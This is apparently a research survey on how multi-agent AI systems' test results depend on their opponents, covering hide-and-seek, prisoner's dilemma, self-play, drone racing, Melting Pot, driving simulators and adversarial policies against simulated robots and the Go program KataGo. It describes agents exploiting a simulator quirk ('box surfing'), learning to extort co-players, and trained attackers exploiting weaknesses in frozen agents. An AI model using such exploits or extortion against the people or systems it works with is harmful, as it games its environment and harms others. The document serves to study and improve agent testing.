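| Side | New strategy | Approximate number of games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and lock it | 25 million |
| Seekers | Drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the arena before building | 110 million |
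| Seekers | Climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Riding a box, which the researchers called box surfing, exploits a quirk of the simulator. An agent can push itself in any direction even when it is off the ground, so if it holds on to the box beneath it, the box moves too. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps away, so the last two strategies surprised them.

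Hiders trained against a fixed seeker that only chased would never have learned to lock the ramps, because a fort would always have kept that seeker out. A designer could have written a script for seekers that climb ramps, and hiders would probably have learned to defend against it. But nobody would have written a script for box surfing, because nobody knew it was possible.

Seekers might have learned box surfing even against frozen hiders that always locked the ramps, because the seekers would have had the same reason to look for another way in. But a single fixed opponent cannot produce the whole sequence of strategies, because each new strategy was a reply to the one before it.

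Baker and colleagues did not measure this difference either. In their reported comparisons, they changed the variety of the arenas, the amount of data per update and the design of the networks, while both sides kept learning. In the least varied arenas, with one player on each side and no walls, the contest stopped developing after two stages. They also trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. These agents moved boxes much less when the reward covered everything they could observe than when it covered only the boxes' positions. Agents trained through competition did not need a designer to narrow the reward in this way, but the result does not show whether learning opponents have a different effect from fixed ones.

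For about 75 million games, forts protected the hiders from seekers that had not yet learned to use a ramp. The forts would have passed a safety test against those seekers, even though the ramps were in the arena from the start.

### Learning to cooperate or to defect

Hide-and-seek is a zero-sum game. In games where both sides can gain, the choice of training partners can decide whether an agent cooperates at all. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, demonstrated this with the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they receive these points:

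| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 each | Agent −1, other player 2 |
| Agent defects | Agent 2, other player −1 | 0 each |

In a single round, defecting earns the agent one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. But each player gets 0 if both defect and 1 if both cooperate. The game in the experiment lasts 100 rounds, so a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier.

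Weis and colleagues used two kinds of co-player, fixed and learning. Each fixed player has five set probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The researchers drew all five at random, so some fixed players return favours, some punish cooperation and many barely react. The learning players are neural networks that take in the whole history of the game. In the main experiment, each learner played half its games against fixed players and half against another learner, without being told which kind it was facing.

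They repeated the experiment with two learning algorithms. One was A2C, the method that did well in friend or foe. The other was a new method that trains a network to predict how the game will continue, simulates 15 rounds ahead for each possible action, and shifts the agent's choices towards the action with the better forecast. The results depended on the training partners:

| Training partners | What the learners came to do |
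|---|---|
| Half fixed players, half another learner | Cooperate with each other |
| Another learner only | Defect |
| The same half-and-half mix, with the co-player's identity revealed | Defect with each other |
| Fixed players only | Adapt to each player within a game, which leaves them open to extortion |

The proposed explanation has three steps, and Weis and colleagues tested each separately. The first is that training against varied fixed players teaches an agent to adapt. No single policy is best against all of them, so the agent has to work out from the first rounds whom it is facing and then switch to the best reply. Its network does not change during a game, so it adapts by responding to the history, which is known as in-context learning. When they trained an agent only against fixed players, it quickly found the best reply to each fixed strategy they tried.

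Second, adaptation makes an agent vulnerable to extortion. An extorter rewards cooperation just often enough to make it worthwhile and keeps the larger share of the gains. Suppose it cooperates with probability p if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. By cooperating, the other player loses 1 point now but gains 2p points on average in the next round, because the extorter may cooperate in return. Cooperating is therefore the better choice whenever p is above ½. If p is ¾, a player that always cooperates averages 0.5 points a round, compared with 0 if it always defects. The extorter averages 1.25, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation.

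To check whether agents discover this, Weis and colleagues froze the agent that had trained on fixed players and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. It averaged about 1.25 points a round with A2C and about 0.9 with the prediction method, where it still scored more than its opponent. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and the researchers suspect it had found a more complicated way to exploit its opponent, so extortion may not explain all of its score.

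In the third step, the researchers took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each agent's behaviour made cooperating more rewarding for the other than defecting. The agents became more cooperative within individual games, and training then strengthened this change from one game to the next. The agents that used the prediction method ended up cooperating. Some pairs of A2C agents began to cooperate but later went back to defecting, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

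According to this explanation, the half-and-half mix works because the fixed players force the learners to keep adapting. This adaptation lets each learner try to extort the other, and these attempts push both towards cooperation.

Two experiments support this account, each removing part of the set-up. In one, the researchers removed the fixed players, so the learners no longer had varied opponents to adapt to. In the other, they kept the mix of opponents but told each learner whom it was facing, including the five probabilities of any fixed player, so it did not need to infer anything from the history. The learners ended in mutual defection in both cases.

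In the experiment without fixed players, the researchers also changed the prediction method's starting data, replacing 200,000 games between fixed players with random moves. This could have contributed to the defection. But A2C, which used no such starting data, also ended in defection, so the absence of fixed players is probably the main cause.

Tests against fixed players alone could easily mislead a tester about these agents. An agent trained only on fixed players would do very well against similar ones, but the result would not show that a learning opponent could take most of the gains. Partway through the mixed training, agents defected heavily against fixed players that did not return favours, while starting to cooperate with other learners. Someone who tested these agents only against randomly drawn fixed players would have expected far too little cooperation between copies.

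The experiment shows that the same learning method can produce opposite behaviour depending on which opponent the agent trains with. However, it covers only one simple game and small networks, and more cooperation is not always safer, as the example of pricing programs shows.

### Stronger opponents and self-play

Experiments that compare training opponents do not consistently support training an agent against the strongest opponent available, or against a copy of itself that improves along with it. Hide-and-seek suggests this approach, which is attractive for any contest, from sumo to drone racing.

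Bansal and colleagues tested one part of it directly. They trained four sumo agents by self-play with the same method and changed only how old the opponents could be. One agent always met the latest version of its opponent, which is usually the strongest. The others met versions drawn at random from the latest fifth of the training history, the latest half or the whole of it. All four then played each other at 30 points during training, with 800 games per pairing each time. Draws were possible, so the average win rates do not have to centre on 50%:

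| Opponents in training | Win rate, human-shaped body | Win rate, four-legged body |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Latest fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| Latest half of the history | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the opponent's latest version gave the worst result for both bodies. In that setup, one side can pull ahead early, and the other never recovers. The best mixture of older and newer versions depended on the body. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this is because an untrained human-shaped agent falls over on its own, so beating it teaches little, while an untrained four-legged agent stays on its feet and is still a useful opponent in a small ring.

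They also found that agents trained for a long time with one partner learned to beat that partner but did poorly against opponents from other training runs. To counter this, they trained three policies together and picked each opponent at random from the group's current and past versions. The best human-shaped agent from such a group clearly beat the best of three agents trained separately. For the four-legged body, both methods gave similar results, perhaps because separate runs produced similar styles of play.

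Strength and familiarity are hard to separate when the opponents are past copies of the agent. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared opponents on a clearer scale of strength. Their agent was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which played six games including Connect Four, Nim and Kuhn poker. It trained against a random player, a copy of itself, or a tree-search program, which tries out possible continuations of the game before each move. Allowing the program between 5 and 1,000 trial continuations gave six levels of strength. Before training, the model's win rate, counting draws as half a win, was 57% against the random player, 35% against the weakest search program and 5% against the strongest.

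For each training opponent, the model first played 1,000 episodes. The researchers then estimated the value of every move from how often games with that move ended in a win. They trained the model to imitate the good moves, then to prefer good moves to bad ones. They tested each trained model against a random player, the strongest search program, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The copy was the best training opponent, raising the average win rate in the test from 32% to 50%. Weaker and much stronger opponents helped less. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the games each opponent produces. When one side is much better, it keeps winning in the same few ways, so the model sees fewer different moves. Against a strong program, the model also makes very few moves that lead to a win, so it has little to imitate.

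One experiment tested whether the amount of data could explain the difference by repeating moves from the games against the weakest search program until there were as many as in self-play. The model's results became worse. This rules out the number of examples alone as the reason self-play did better, but variety may still matter, since repeating moves adds no new ones.

"Self-play" has a different meaning here than in hide-and-seek. In the comparison of training opponents, the agent played an equally strong copy of itself that did not learn during the games. The result therefore supports training against an equal, but it is not evidence about opponents that keep improving. When the researchers repeated the procedure with newer versions of the model, its results improved at first and then fell slightly in the third round, which they attribute to overfitting.

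Strong players can be poor opponents to practise against but still good examples to imitate. The model improved significantly when it imitated the winning moves from games between two equally strong search programs. Imitating much stronger programs helped less, because their play was too different from the model's own. Self-play after imitation added another 2.4 percentage points against the strongest search program.

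The average of 50% also conceals large differences between the test opponents:

| Test opponent | Win rate before training | Win rate after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 55% |
| Strongest search program | 6% | 11% |

After training against the opponent that gave the best average results, the model nearly doubled its win rate against GPT-4, but it still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim against the strongest search program. A test against GPT-4 alone would suggest that the model had become the better player and would miss these losses.

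In *PillagerBench*, self-play made an agent better in one contest and worse in another. The agent, TactiCrafter, controls a two-player team in two-minute Minecraft contests. Its language model's weights never change. After each game, it rewrites its notes on tactics, how the game world works and what the opposing team seems to be doing. It played 20 games in a row against an identical copy that was learning in the same way. Every five games, the researchers tested it against the benchmark's scripted teams. They ran the whole procedure three times for each contest.

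In Mushroom War, each team mainly has to harvest mushrooms from its own area as fast as possible. After 15 games of self-play, TactiCrafter's average result against the scripted teams improved from 8 points behind to 1.8 points behind. In Dash & Dine, the teams gather ingredients from shared farms and cook food, and one team's choices limit what the other can make. TactiCrafter's result in this game got steadily worse, from 3 points ahead to 5.2 points behind after 20 games.

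*PillagerBench*'s explanation is that the opponent's strategy matters much more in Dash & Dine than in Mushroom War. In Mushroom War, practice makes a team more efficient, which helps against any opponent. In Dash & Dine, TactiCrafter learned tactics that beat its copy but did not suit the scripted teams. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin because each test result comes from only 15 short games, three against each of five scripted teams.

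Another experiment in the same work supports the explanation without using self-play. TactiCrafter played five games against one scripted team, and then a sixth game against either the same team or a different one. The table gives its average results in the sixth game:

| Contest | Opponent in the sixth game | Average lead in points | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom War | Same team | +0.3 | 33% |
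| Mushroom War | Different team | −3.7 | 33% |
| Dash & Dine | Same team | +2.7 | 60% |
| Dash & Dine | Different team | −2.0 | 44% |

TactiCrafter did about four or five points worse in both contests when its opponent changed, but its win rate fell only in Dash & Dine. A tester who counted only wins would have missed the effect in Mushroom War. Some of what TactiCrafter had learned carried over, since its average point difference against an unfamiliar team was still better than in its first game without any experience.

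## Experiments that give a finished agent a new opponent

Researchers check whether an existing agent's test results hold against new opponents by freezing the agent and changing only the opponent. Any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the change of opponent.

### Cross-play tables

Researchers often organise such an experiment as a cross-play table. They run the same training procedure several times to produce separate groups of agents, then pair the agents from each run with the agents from every other run. Each row stands for an agent, each column for an opponent, and each cell holds the average result of that pairing. The diagonal cells show results for agents that trained together, and the rest show results for agents from different runs.

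MacQueen and Wright's matching game, in which two players earn 1 if they make the same choice, gives a small example. Suppose that three training runs settle on a, b and a:

| | Partner from run 1 (a) | Partner from run 2 (b) | Partner from run 3 (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from run 1 (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent from run 2 (b) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent from run 3 (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The familiar pairings average 1 and the unfamiliar ones average one third. A developer who tested each run only with its own partners would see three perfect agents. The second average is a little misleading, because runs 1 and 3 work perfectly together and run 2 works with neither.

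Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure based on such tables, which they called joint-policy correlation. If D is the average of the diagonal cells and O is the average of the others, the proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D

They applied it to pairs of agents that learned at the same time in small grid worlds, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. The training runs differed only in the seed of the random number generator. In laser tag, an agent that hits the other twice with a light beam earns a point and sends the other back to a starting place. In the other two games, the agents collect apples or find their way to a destination. Each cell is the two players' combined score, averaged over 100 games of 1,000 steps:

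| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, larger map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Collecting apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The losses in laser tag were large even though the new opponents differed little from the old ones, having learned the same game by the same method for the same length of time. The loss was twice as high on the larger map, where an agent sees less of the action. The other two games showed almost no loss, presumably because agents in them can mostly ignore each other.

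Whether a loss of this kind is bad depends on the measure. In laser tag, an agent loses no points when tagged, so the combined score is the number of tags. If a tester counted tags as injuries, the same table would show that agents are safer with strangers than with training partners.

Lanctot and colleagues also tried a training method that reduces the loss by building agents in levels. The agent at level 0 moves at random, and each higher-level agent learns to play against a changing mixture of the other player's policies. With ten levels, the loss fell to under 6% on the small map and 15% on the larger one. When paired with their training partners, the new agents scored about 7% less than the old ones, so a developer who ran only that test would have kept the old method.

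A cross-play table can show that an agent's results depend on its opponent, and how much they vary within the panel of opponents the researchers chose. It gives no failure rate for opponents outside the panel. When the panel consists of repeated runs of one training method, a large loss is strong evidence that the agent's results depend on its opponent. A small loss is only weak evidence that the agent is safe, because people and other companies' agents may differ from the panel far more than its members differ from one another. The panel may also lack an opponent that would make the agent fail, so some researchers train one for that purpose. Economists have also used cross-play on pricing programs, and the section on simulated markets covers their results.

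### A network defender and two attackers

The panel can also consist of scripts. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed the use of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity and ran small experiments on the problems they found. One experiment uses MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 computers, in which a learned defender tries to keep an attacker away from a critical server. The attacker follows one of two scripts. "B-line" heads straight for the server, while "Meander" tries to take over the whole network on the way.

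The researchers trained defenders against B-line, against Meander or against a mixture, and tested each against all three. The best possible score is 0. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals:

| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
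| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Mixture | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The B-line specialist scored −19.0 against the attacker it was trained to face and −104.1 against the unfamiliar one. A developer who tested it only against the first attacker would have had no warning of the drop.

About 42 points of the 85-point drop arise because Meander is the harder attacker to stop, since even the defender that trained against it scored only −61.0. The other 43 are the gap between the two specialists when both face Meander, and only this part measures what the B-line specialist lost by not having trained against it. In any cross-play table, comparing scores along a row mixes the opponents' difficulty with their novelty, so it is fairer to compare scores down a column, where the agents face the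 same opponent.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that training against a mixture of attackers reduces the problem, because the mixed defender did better than the specialists in the mixed test and against the attackers the specialists had not met. The second comparison holds, since the mixed defender beat the B-line specialist by 25 points against Meander and the Meander specialist by 39 points against B-line.

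But the mixed defender did worse than each specialist against the opponent that specialist had trained on. It scored −40.2 against B-line, where the specialist scored −19.0, and −79.2 against Meander, where the specialist scored −61.0 (the Meander intervals just overlap). In the mixed test it led the B-line specialist by 1.2 points, and its whole confidence interval lies inside the specialist's. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that mixed training improved the worst result in the row, from −104.1 to −79.2, and left the average about the same.

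The best defender then depends on how often the developer expects each attacker to appear. Weighted by those frequencies, the scores in the table are best for the B-line specialist when Meander makes up less than about 46% of attacks, for the mixed defender between about 46% and 68%, and for the Meander specialist above that. These limits are rough because the intervals are wide, and they don't cover a third kind of attacker.

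A much smaller change than a new script can do similar damage. In another experiment, the researchers changed only who moves first in each round. A defender that had always moved first saw its score fall from −17.2 to −72.7 when it had to move second. A defender that had always moved second lost little when it had to move first, falling from −15.8 to −21.0.

Of the 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 in the review, 23 did not adequately address how conditions in cybersecurity change over time, and another 13 addressed only part of the problem. These counts cover every kind of change, including software updates and new network layouts. The papers most often left out changes in the behaviour of other actors, for example by assuming a fixed attacker, but the review gives no separate figure for this. It also excluded work in which several agents learn together, where changing opponents would be hardest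 to overlook.

### Drones that race copies of themselves

Attackers and defenders have opposite goals. Racing drones also compete, but none of them gains from a crash. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained small drones to fly three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates, at up to 22 metres a second. The training rewarded progress and a high place in the race, and penalised collisions and flying very close to another drone. A serious collision usually ends the flight, so the main safety measure is the share of the course that a drone completes.

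The researchers compared five ways of training, all with the same learning algorithm, called PPO:

| Training regime | Opponents during training | Average lap in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-agent | None, and the drone cannot observe others | 4.93 s |
| Independent | Three other drones that learn at the same time | 5.02 s |
| Self-play | Past versions of the learner | 5.06 s |
| League | Past versions three quarters of the time, otherwise policies from a fixed pool | 4.96 s |
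| League, simpler network | As for the league | Not stated |

The fixed pool held 20 policies. Four were single-agent racers, which fly fast and ignore their opponents, and sixteen came from different stages of an independent training run. The last regime tests whether the network's design matters. It uses a simpler network that receives a fixed list of rivals, while the other three regimes with opponents use an attention mechanism that can take in any number of rivals in any order.

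In the largest test, four policies from each regime formed a group of 20. Geles and colleagues drew 1,000 line-ups from the group and ran each 64 times from different starting positions, for a total of 64,000 four-drone races. Single-agent racers won the most races, but they also crashed the most and failed to finish most of their races. Self-play drones completed about 80% of the course. League drones had the highest completion rate and were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower than the single-agent racers. Most crashes were between drones, not into gates or walls. The exception was the league drone with the simpler network, which hit gates more often than it hit rivals, so varied opponents were evidently not enough without a network that could make use of them.

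A time trial would have misled a developer here. The single-agent policy is the fastest when it flies alone, and nothing in its behaviour looks unsafe. It cannot observe other drones, so it flies the same line when they are present, and whether that line is safe depends on which other drones are on it.

The comparison between self-play and league training somewhat favours the league, because the league drones had practised against two of the five kinds of policy in the test group and the self-play drones had not. The result shows that practice with reckless and idiosyncratic racers helps against racers of those types. It is less informative about types that neither training method included.

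A second test raced each policy against copies of itself in fields of one to eight drones. The test used four policies from each regime, and each policy flew 64 races per field size. When four copies of a single-agent policy raced each other, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%, because all four aimed for the same ideal line.

The four independent drones that had learned together avoided each other almost perfectly because they had settled on compatible racing lines. When Geles and colleagues filled the race with copies of one of them, all the copies chose the same line, and average completion dropped to about 60% of the course. Each drone had learned to avoid its three training partners rather than drones in general.

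A developer can therefore rely on a test with the original training partners for some products but not others. A team of four drones that always fly together, each with its own policy, would be about as safe as in the test. But a company that installed the best of the four policies in every drone it sold would get the 60%.

Self-play and league drones both completed about 90% with four copies in the race. This is unsurprising, because both had trained largely against earlier versions of themselves. Both did worse in bigger fields, but the league drones did better than the self-play drones, completing 56% with eight in the race. No drone had met more than three rivals in training, but eight drones would crowd the course whatever their training, so the league drones' drop from 90% to 56% combines the effects of congestion and unfamiliarity. Averaged over all field sizes, the league drones crashed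 in 23.3% of cases and the single-agent drones in 78.0%.

Geles and colleagues then flew the league policy on real drones, without further training, against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion. Each drone's flight counts as one trial:

| Race | League policy: flights | League policy: course completed | Champion: flights | Champion: course completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
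| Two league drones | 6 | 100% | – | – |
| Three league drones | 9 | 100% | – | – |
| Four league drones | 12 | 90.9% | – | – |
| One league drone and the champion | 5 | 100% | 5 | 53.3% |
| Three league drones and the champion | 12 | 91.7% | 4 | 58.3% |

The figures for four drones are close to the 90% from simulation, so the simulated test predicted the real one well on this point. The nine races against humans are too few to predict much. Completing five flights out of five is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

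The races were also an easy test of avoiding a human, because the league drones usually led. Geles and colleagues observe that a drone racing a single opponent has almost no risk of hitting that opponent once ahead. One drone touched the champion's in mid-air during the one-against-one races. No drone from the other training regimes flew against the champion, so the experiment can't show that varied training partners caused the league drones' good record with a human.

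The champion's results show that opponents change people's behaviour too. He completed all ten of his solo flights but, on average, little more than half the course when racing against others, so his solo flights would have been a poor predictor of his racing. He explained that pilots who fall behind at the start are pushed into riskier lines to catch up.

### Opponents held back for the test

In most fields of machine learning, researchers test a system on data it has not seen in training. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) applied this rule to opponents in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Melting Pot is a collection of small video-game worlds for two to sixteen players. An agent may train in a world for as long as its developers like. For the test, it enters the same world with players it has never met, which the researchers trained in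 advance and then froze.

Some of these held-out players only try to earn points. The designers gave others a particular way of behaving by rewarding specific actions and linking the resulting habits with a short script. For example, in a world where the players share a river that someone has to clean, one held-out player cleans only if others are cleaning.

Leibo and colleagues explain their test with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars and cannot know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road. They therefore use three kinds of scenario. In visitor mode, the tested agents are a minority among unfamiliar agents and have to adapt to how the majority behaves. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few unfamiliar agents join them. In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one agent, as in the drone races between copies.

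The first version had 21 worlds and about 85 scenarios. The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, and with "prosocial" variants in which all players shared their rewards. They scaled most scores between that of an agent acting at random and that of an "exploiter", which had trained directly on the test scenario.

Some agents did well with their training partners but not with unfamiliar ones. In a stag hunt, where players gain most by cooperating but risk having a partner who doesn't, two of the prosocial algorithms matched their selfish versions during training but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had trained only with partners who cooperated, so they had not learned how to respond to one who didn't. The same thing happened in a second coordination game.

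The universalization test exposed a different fault. In a world where players must keep two chemical cycles going, one algorithm's agents did well in training and among strangers but badly in groups made up of copies of one agent, because some had specialised in one job and relied on others to do the rest. No single one of the three modes would have revealed both faults, so a developer who tried only one could have passed an agent that fails in another.

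Melting Pot can also measure how well the other players do when the tested agents join them, which is closer to a measure of safety than the agents' own scores. The prosocial agents generally ranked below the selfish ones by their own scores, but in most worlds the unfamiliar players they joined earned more than those joined by selfish agents. In a game of chicken, those players' total income rose a great deal, though it was shared slightly less equally.

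*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the collection to more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. Of the three algorithms, the one that had ranked last now ranked first, and the other two kept their order behind it. The researchers attribute this mainly to adding a component that rescales rewards to the winner, which only the earlier leader had used before. They also introduced a new set of opponents, but the change in ranking is probably not evidence about the effect of opponents.

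In several groups of worlds, all the algorithms scored about the same as a random agent when they faced unfamiliar agents. In one cooking scenario, the random agent outscored every trained agent. The unfamiliar agents there were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

Scaled scores can also hide failures. In a coin-collecting game, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent looked strong by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues saw from watching the games, however, that none had learned to cooperate. In some other scenarios, the exploiter did no better than random play, which also inflated the scores.

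The held-out players are new to the agent, but they are fixed policies that don't learn during the test, and most come from the same family of algorithms as the agents they test. The test can show that an agent fails to cope with unfamiliar players, but passing the 250 scenarios doesn't show how it would behave with people or with players that learn its behavior and adjust.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

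Developers often have to test driving programs against either replayed cars, which ignore the tested car, or scripted ones, which respond to it crudely. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who wants to change lanes and may edge towards the next lane so that the car behind makes room. A replayed car never makes room, so a program that merges this way can look dangerous in replay even if human drivers would have let it in.

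*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compares ways of simulating the other cars when the tested car leaves the original driver's path. Replaying the other cars' recorded movements led to many collisions, while traffic models trained on recordings led to far fewer. One model reacted better than another, hitting the tested car less often, even though it imitated the recordings less accurately.

One might expect, then, that making the traffic react always lowers the collision rate. *REINS* (2026) provides a direct check on recorded motorway traffic. In one version the other cars replay their journeys. In the other, cars within 50 metres switch to a standard car-following script as soon as they interact with the tested car. The collision rates of two driving programs went up:

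| Driving program | Replayed cars | Cars that react |
|---|---|---|
| REINS | 6.12% | 6.94% |
| Plan-R1 | 12.78% | 15.36% |

The replay test ranked the two programs correctly, but it understated their collision rates among reacting cars, by about an eighth for one and a sixth for the other. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that a program collided less among replayed cars than among scripted ones, but Wei and colleagues found the opposite in their parking experiment.

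The disagreement may come from how far the tested car strays from the recorded route. Replayed traffic leaves room for a program that drives much as the original driver did, because the real cars left room for that driver. If the program drives differently, replayed cars may drive into it. Scripted cars respond in both cases, but their stiff reactions can create conflicts that did not occur on the real road. None of the three experiments tested this explanation.

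*CaRL* (2025) compares scores instead of collisions. It uses nuPlan, a simulator built from real recordings, which combines safety, progress and comfort into a score out of 100. A policy that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning scored 91.3 among replayed cars and 90.6 among scripted ones. A leading rule-based program scored above 92 in both. Programs that had learned by imitating recorded drivers scored between 85 and 90 among replayed cars but had difficulty with the scripted cars, which reacted to them, because their training had not included this situation. The kind of traffic therefore affected the imitators' performance more than that of the other two programs.

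Reacting traffic comes in more than one kind, and Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, argue that simple scripts can bias the rankings of driving programs. Peng and colleagues provide figures. They tested the same finished programs in nuPlan among scripted cars and among cars driven by a learned model, which reacts in more varied and humanlike ways. On a set of difficult scenes, the order reversed:

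| Driving program | Scripted cars | Learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with a learned part) | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| The human driver's recorded route | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The rule-based programs scored highest when the surrounding cars followed rules, but the learned programs scored higher when those cars were learned too. On a random sample of scenes, the learned programs also gained from the switch to learned cars, but PDM-Closed stayed ahead of both, scoring 90.6 among learned cars against 88.5 for Diffusion-Planner. A developer concerned mostly with routine traffic would therefore have chosen PDM-Closed after either test.

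Peng and colleagues read the reversal as a sign that rule-based programs benefit from how predictable scripted cars are. The last row of the table gives this some support. Among scripted cars, the route a competent human drove scored lower than either rule-based program, which suggests that normal driving loses points in this traffic. But the new test may have its own bias. Its traffic model belongs to the same family of methods as the winner, Diffusion-Planner. Only the cars most involved with the tested car use that model. The rest replay their recordings, so the recorded human route fits in well with them.

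## Experiments that train an opponent to beat a finished agent

To find an opponent that a test panel lacks, researchers can freeze the finished agent and train an adversarial policy, or attacker, against it.

Freezing the agent makes it simpler to train an attacker. Because the agent no longer changes, researchers can treat it as part of the attacker's environment and use the same learning methods as for an agent acting alone. The attacker plays the agent repeatedly, receives a reward when the agent fails, and gradually learns what causes failures. It does not need to see inside the agent's network, although some methods let it run the network on a given position to find out how the agent would respond.

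A failure rate is hard to interpret unless we know how much compute the attacker needed. With enough compute, anyone could train a generally better player, whose wins would not reveal any particular weakness in the agent. Researchers therefore report this amount, usually as a share of the compute used to train the agent, and check whether the attacker can beat other opponents. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) measures robustness as the smallest amount of compute that would produce an attacker with a chosen win rate, by any training method. Nobody can try every method, so an experiment can only set an upper limit on that amount, equal to the compute its own attacker used.

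### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained attackers against the simulated wrestlers, runners and penalty kickers of Bansal and colleagues. Those agents had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps and could beat a range of normal opponents. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

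In the contest between a runner and a blocker, a normal blocker won 47% of games, while the attacker won 86% without ever standing up. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over even though the attacker never touched it.

To find out why the attacker won, Gleave and colleagues stopped the runner from seeing its opponent's position and always showed it a typical starting position instead. The runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but the runner beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attacker had evidently won by moving its body into positions that the runner's network handled badly.

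The method did not always work. In sumo between humanlike bodies, a player that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One wrestler fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other wrestlers, attackers won only 62% and 45% of games, a smaller share than normal opponents won. Attackers also did poorly against four-legged wrestlers. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an agent is easier to confuse when its opponent controls more of what it observes. A humanlike opponent's joints supply 24 of the numbers an agent observes, while a four-legged opponent's supply 15. But the two bodies also differ in other ways, such as how easily they fall, so this comparison only weakly supports the idea.

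Further training against the attacker protected the runner only from that attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the improved runner. The new attacker lay on the ground and tripped the runner, and it won at least as often as the first attacker had.

### A superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by self-play, and it chooses each move by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in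 visits, and above roughly 128 visits per move KataGo is better than any human.

The attacker also searched ahead and predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network. At first it would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against earlier, weaker versions and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stones scattered through KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules in use counted them as alive, so KataGo lost the territory.

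Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker in the same way against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness, in ordinary play. It builds a small group of stones, lures KataGo into forming a ring around them, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's network estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

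This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, far more than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attack used about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later estimated 10%.

The attacker loses to amateur Go players whom KataGo easily beats, so the attacker wins against KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

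### Defences and new attacks

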